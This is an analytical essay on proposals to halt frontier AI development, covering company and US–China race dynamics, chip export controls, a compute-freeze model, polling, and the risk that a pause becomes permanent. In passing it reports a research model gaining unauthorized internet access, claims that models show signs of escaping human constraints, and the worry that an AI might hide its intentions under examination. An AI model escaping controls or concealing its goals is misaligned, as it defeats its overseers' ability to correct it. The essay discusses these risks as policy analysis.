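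Anthropic's conduct gives some support to both of them. Constantin reports that, besides the delay, the company has moved dozens of technical staff from making its models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. It now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. The company gives something up by taking these steps. But it has also removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Amodei says that Anthropic would still stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but outsiders now have only his word for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its head wants to slow.

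OpenAI's record is mixed too. Its agents caused the Hugging Face incident, and it later paused training of its most capable models for under two weeks. In September Altman told the UN Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us", whereas in 2019 he had said that technology happens because it is possible. The two companies may also differ less in safety than they would have to for the race reply to work. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck, and that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

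A government could largely solve the problem of competition between companies in its own country, because a law applies to careful and careless firms alike. Amodei accepts this, and notes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The fear that a less careful American company would build AGI is therefore a reason for regulation, and it justifies continuing to race only until that regulation is in place. A company's interests also differ from the public's. Grace wrote in TIME that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors may care a lot.

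Employees face a smaller version of the same argument, that if they leave, someone less careful will take their job. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, told safety-minded staff to leave anyway in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He rejects both the claim that one company must win because only it will behave well and the claim that America must beat China. He thinks no company and neither country is prepared to build AI safely, so it matters little which gets there first. He grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks their work does too little to slow the race and sometimes gives way to shipping the next model.

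Bengio has an interest in this, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and wants to hire such people. His advice could also make the companies more reckless without slowing them much, if those who leave are the ones most willing to object to a dangerous training run. The advice works best if many people leave together, or if their departures prompt governments to act.

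Some evidence suggests that belief in the race helps sustain it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, described "this atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and focused on making their own work safe. Prominent staff who stayed publicly endorsed his warning, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). When people each expect the others to continue, they can keep a project going that many of them would prefer to stop.

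### "China will lead"

The argument that others will build it anyway is harder to answer for countries than for companies, because no American law binds China. China clearly has the ability to continue. Its best models are some months behind the American frontier, and it could probably reach today's frontier without American companies pushing ahead. Progress much beyond that might be slower. Amodei wrote in January that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, says democracies have "a substantial lead in compute", the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

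One argument against an indefinite American halt is that it would eventually use up a lead of this kind. But the lead is also a reason not to race at full speed, since a country that is ahead can slow down without immediately falling behind. Mowshowitz, who usually criticizes Amodei's reasoning severely, agrees with him that America's advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions.

China's intentions are harder to read. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency said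 the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

None of this commits China to slowing down. A government can regulate AI while racing to build it, and warnings about global risks are useful in diplomacy whether or not the leadership believes them. But each side's view of the danger matters in Grace's game, and the Qiushi essay is evidence against the common assumption that China's leaders see no danger. The essay makes the claim that China would never agree weaker than it was in January, though still plausible.

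Chinese officials have to make the same guess about the United States, from equally mixed signals. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and it has since backed an accord on superintelligence that, according to Amodei, recommends placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. American voters might welcome a slower pace. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast. But Amodei's January essay called on democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily and to help their intelligence services weaken autocracies from within. A Chinese strategist who read it would have good reason to expect the United States to build AGI.

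Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when wars also depend on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. If AI becomes powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, he adds, it is not obvious that the United States would still control its own AI. In terms of Grace's game, he is questioning whether the loser loses 10. If the loss is smaller, a country has less reason to build because its rival does.

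Even if two governments agreed about the danger, they would still have to agree on where to stop. Grace's players start level, so neither falls behind if neither builds, but a freeze today would leave China second. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will refuse any deal that keeps it second permanently, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it might also convince Beijing that the Americans want a pause in order to stay ahead, which would again give each side a reason to build.

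## Could a halt be enforced, and how long would it last?

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and very few companies can make them. PauseAI argues in *The Feasibility of a Pause* that this makes a halt enforceable. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture the most advanced chips, and Nvidia, in California, designs the ones that most AI companies buy. Governments could track these chips much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons, find out who has enough to train a frontier model, and forbid the training. They could also refuse chips to countries that didn't join an agreement to pause.

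Nvidia is the weakest entry on this list, because Google designs its own AI chips and trains its Gemini models on them. But TSMC makes Google's chips too, so its factories are still a good place to start counting chips.

Besides counting chips, inspectors would have to know where they went and what people were doing with them. An advanced chip factory is very hard to hide, and a data centre big enough for frontier training is fairly hard to hide. Splitting the work between smaller sites doesn't help a cheat much, since it takes at least as many chips, and probably more to make up for slow connections. Inspectors would struggle to tell training from ordinary use, because companies do both on the same chips. A cap on the total number of chips would avoid this problem, but it would restrict the services that PauseAI wants to leave alone.

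PauseAI is right that its proposal would not affect products people already use. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, adds that people have barely begun to use what today's models can do. In *Stop!* (2026), he also supports continuing to build specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and the protein-structure model AlphaFold. He admits that stopping might cause short-term economic pain.

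PauseAI is less convincing when it says that campaigners do not face many companies that can lobby or workers who would lose their jobs. Amodei wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation, which he blamed on the "literally trillions of dollars per year" at stake.

PauseAI also claims that few countries need to join at first, because a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would pause the most advanced work while the rest of the world seems "pretty far behind". That overstates China's lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months, even after new American restrictions. An American ban might therefore pause the most advanced work for most of a year, so China would need to join fairly soon. A ban in California alone would be weaker,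 because companies could move their training to another state.

### What export controls have achieved

The closest thing to an international compute limit today is the American restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022. In a footnote to his January essay, Amodei calls export controls "simple" and writes that they "appear to mostly just work". Yet in the same essay he cites "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism" as a reason nobody could persuade authoritarian states to stop.

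These statements are consistent only on a narrow reading. Export controls can slow a country down without its agreement, but they can't verify that a country has kept a promise to stop. They also work mostly in one direction, since the United States can cut Chinese companies off from advanced chips, while China can restrict minerals that chipmakers need but can't cut American companies off from the chips themselves. Amodei expects the controls to gain "a few years" at most, because China will eventually make its own chips. He can therefore fairly say that nobody has a way to hold China to a permanent halt. But his own plan depends on keeping advanced chips from China for a few years, which is a meaningful form of enforcement, and the 2023 open letter asked for a pause of only six months.

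Banned chips have also got past the controls. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand, probably to train its models. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused it of distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a rival's outputs. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. In December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to PBS News.

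Renting was a bigger gap than smuggling in one respect, because a Chinese company could use chips abroad without importing any. In November, BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, announced a rule against this, requiring a licence for advanced AI chips going to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Operators must add together sites they link to share work, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau also added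 licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere.

The same rule formally scrapped a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government had already said it would not enforce that control. This matters for a halt because limits on chips make it harder to train a dangerous model but do little to stop people copying one that already exists.

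Early reports suggest the new rule will hurt Chinese AI developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects to need a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes American AI companies clamping down at the same time as the government. But Moonshot's forecast is only of slower releases, and its Kimi K3 had unsettled Silicon Valley nearly four years after the first chip controls.

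Export controls are imperfect evidence of how well a treaty would work. China has no reason to help the United States enforce them, but a government that had signed a mutual halt and believed in it would police its own companies. On the other hand, a treaty would also have to bind the United States, which no export control does.

### How much time a compute freeze would gain

Even a perfectly enforced limit on chips would not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. A simple model shows how much time it might gain. Suppose that AGI arrives once "effective compute", meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, reaches some fixed level. If compute grows c-fold a year and algorithms improve a-fold, effective compute grows ac-fold. A level that is T years away is then (ac)^T times today's. With compute frozen, only the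 algorithms improve, so the wait becomes:

T × (ln a + ln c) / ln a

Older estimates from the research group Epoch AI suggest that algorithms improve about threefold a year and training compute grows four- to fivefold. With a = 3 and c = 4.5, a freeze on compute turns a five-year wait into about 12 years. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the wait is only about eight years.

More recent figures make a freeze look less valuable, because a freeze prevents less growth when compute is growing more slowly. Epoch estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. But 2.5 may be too low for c, because the largest training run can grow faster than chip sales if a company devotes a larger share of its chips to it.

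The value of a has probably risen. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and it thinks most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. METR did not estimate a, but if effective compute is now growing twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as under the older figures, and c is 2.5, a would have to be around 70. This inference is crude and mainly useful as an extreme case.

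| Algorithmic progress per year (a) | Compute growth per year (c) | A 5-year wait becomes | A 2-year wait becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 4.5× | 11.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 10× | 4.5× | 8.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 2.5× | 9.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 10× | 2.5× | 7.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 70× | 2.5× | 6.1 years | 2.4 years |

The last column matters because a freeze multiplies the time left until AGI. It would add far less time if AGI were two years away than if it were ten, and governments are most likely to act when AGI already looks close.

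The formula also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, which is too pessimistic about a freeze, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test new ideas. If a freeze cut algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year, the 12 years in the first row would become about 19. The size of the slowdown would depend on what the freeze covered. A limit on the largest training runs would still let companies run thousands of smaller experiments and use today's models to look for better algorithms. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) expected very rapid technological development even if compute stopped growing and gains in algorithmic efficiency slowed.

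A compute freeze could therefore delay AGI by years, but a longer halt would also have to restrict research. Those restrictions would be much harder to enforce and defend, because someone can work on an algorithm with a laptop and publishing one is ordinarily free speech.

### Would governments do it?

PauseAI reports that almost 70 percent of the public supports a pause and that more than 60 percent supports an international treaty to ban AGI. Answers to such questions depend on the wording. The October 2026 poll asked whether AI was developing too fast, and people can believe that without supporting a halt. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 percent preferred speed. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll asked more directly about superhuman AI, and 64 percent thought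 either that nobody should develop it until it was provably safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it.

Support is broad, but none of these questions tested whether people would accept a fall in the value of their pensions or a Chinese lead in AI. Voters can also agree with a policy without caring enough to base their vote on it.

Congress has moved towards regulation, though not a pause. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but the company could still train one and use it internally. The SAFE AI Act,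 a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what campaigners want, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

OpenAI has shown that stopping is technically easy. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can now cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop, but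 they were repairs at one company, which chose when to stop and restart. No rival had to stop with it, and pauses this short give investors and staff little reason to leave. An industry-wide halt of several years would be a much harder test.

### What if a halt worked too well?

Some critics worry more that a halt would become permanent than that it would fail. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay on technological inevitability two years later, made this case in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade. Governments might ban it outright, regulate it so strictly that the rules amounted to a ban, or keep extending a temporary measure. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, was supposed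 to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.

Barnett thought a pause would probably be extended by default. If companies had to prove their systems safe, he doubted that they could do so within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. Better hardware and unused ideas would also accumulate during the pause, so capabilities might jump when it ended, and governments that foresaw this would hesitate to end it.

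Barnett also argued that enforcement of a pause would have to get harsher each year. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress would undo the increase. Eventually a small group might be able to train a dangerous system cheaply. He concluded that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a "global police state", though he called this uncertain. Meanwhile, people would go without the wealth and cures that AI might have brought.

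One commenter replied that governments would almost certainly end a pause rather than accept totalitarianism. That is a persuasive reason to doubt that a pause would lead to a police state, but it also implies that the pause might collapse. AI Impacts answered Barnett with examples of regulation that had held technologies back for a long time without a police state. But those technologies did not become cheap enough for a small group to build, so the examples do not address that part of his argument. Barnett accepted that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was nearly strong enough. Many campaigners disagree with him mainly about the strength of that evidence.

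wolajacy, who would rather accept a moderate risk of extinction than never have superintelligence, fears a different route to a permanent halt: investors would leave, and only cheaper hardware would still drive progress. As evidence that markets are easily spooked, wolajacy points to their reaction to Huang's brief departure from Nvidia in November. But cheaper hardware would still count for something. In the simple model above, with a = 3, replacing compute growth of 4.5-fold a year with about 1.35-fold stretches a five-year wait to a little over nine years. To get from there to "never", society would have to lose interest for good, or algorithmic research would have to nearly stop.

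In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds it hard to believe that people would permanently lose interest in AI. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses help for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. She thinks the downside of too much regulation is tiny compared with that of too little, but wonders whether she is missing something.

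Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, agree with wolajacy that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. But they think rushing would destroy the benefits along with everyone who might enjoy them, so they see the choice as one between rushing and taking the time to do it properly. A halt would preserve those benefits only if it could end. *The Problem*, from their Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the minimum condition for ending it as a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence "without destroying ourselves". A consensus is easier to reach than the strict proof Barnett had in mind, but governments would still have to agree on whose opinions counted towards it, and every company waiting to resume would have a stake in that decision.
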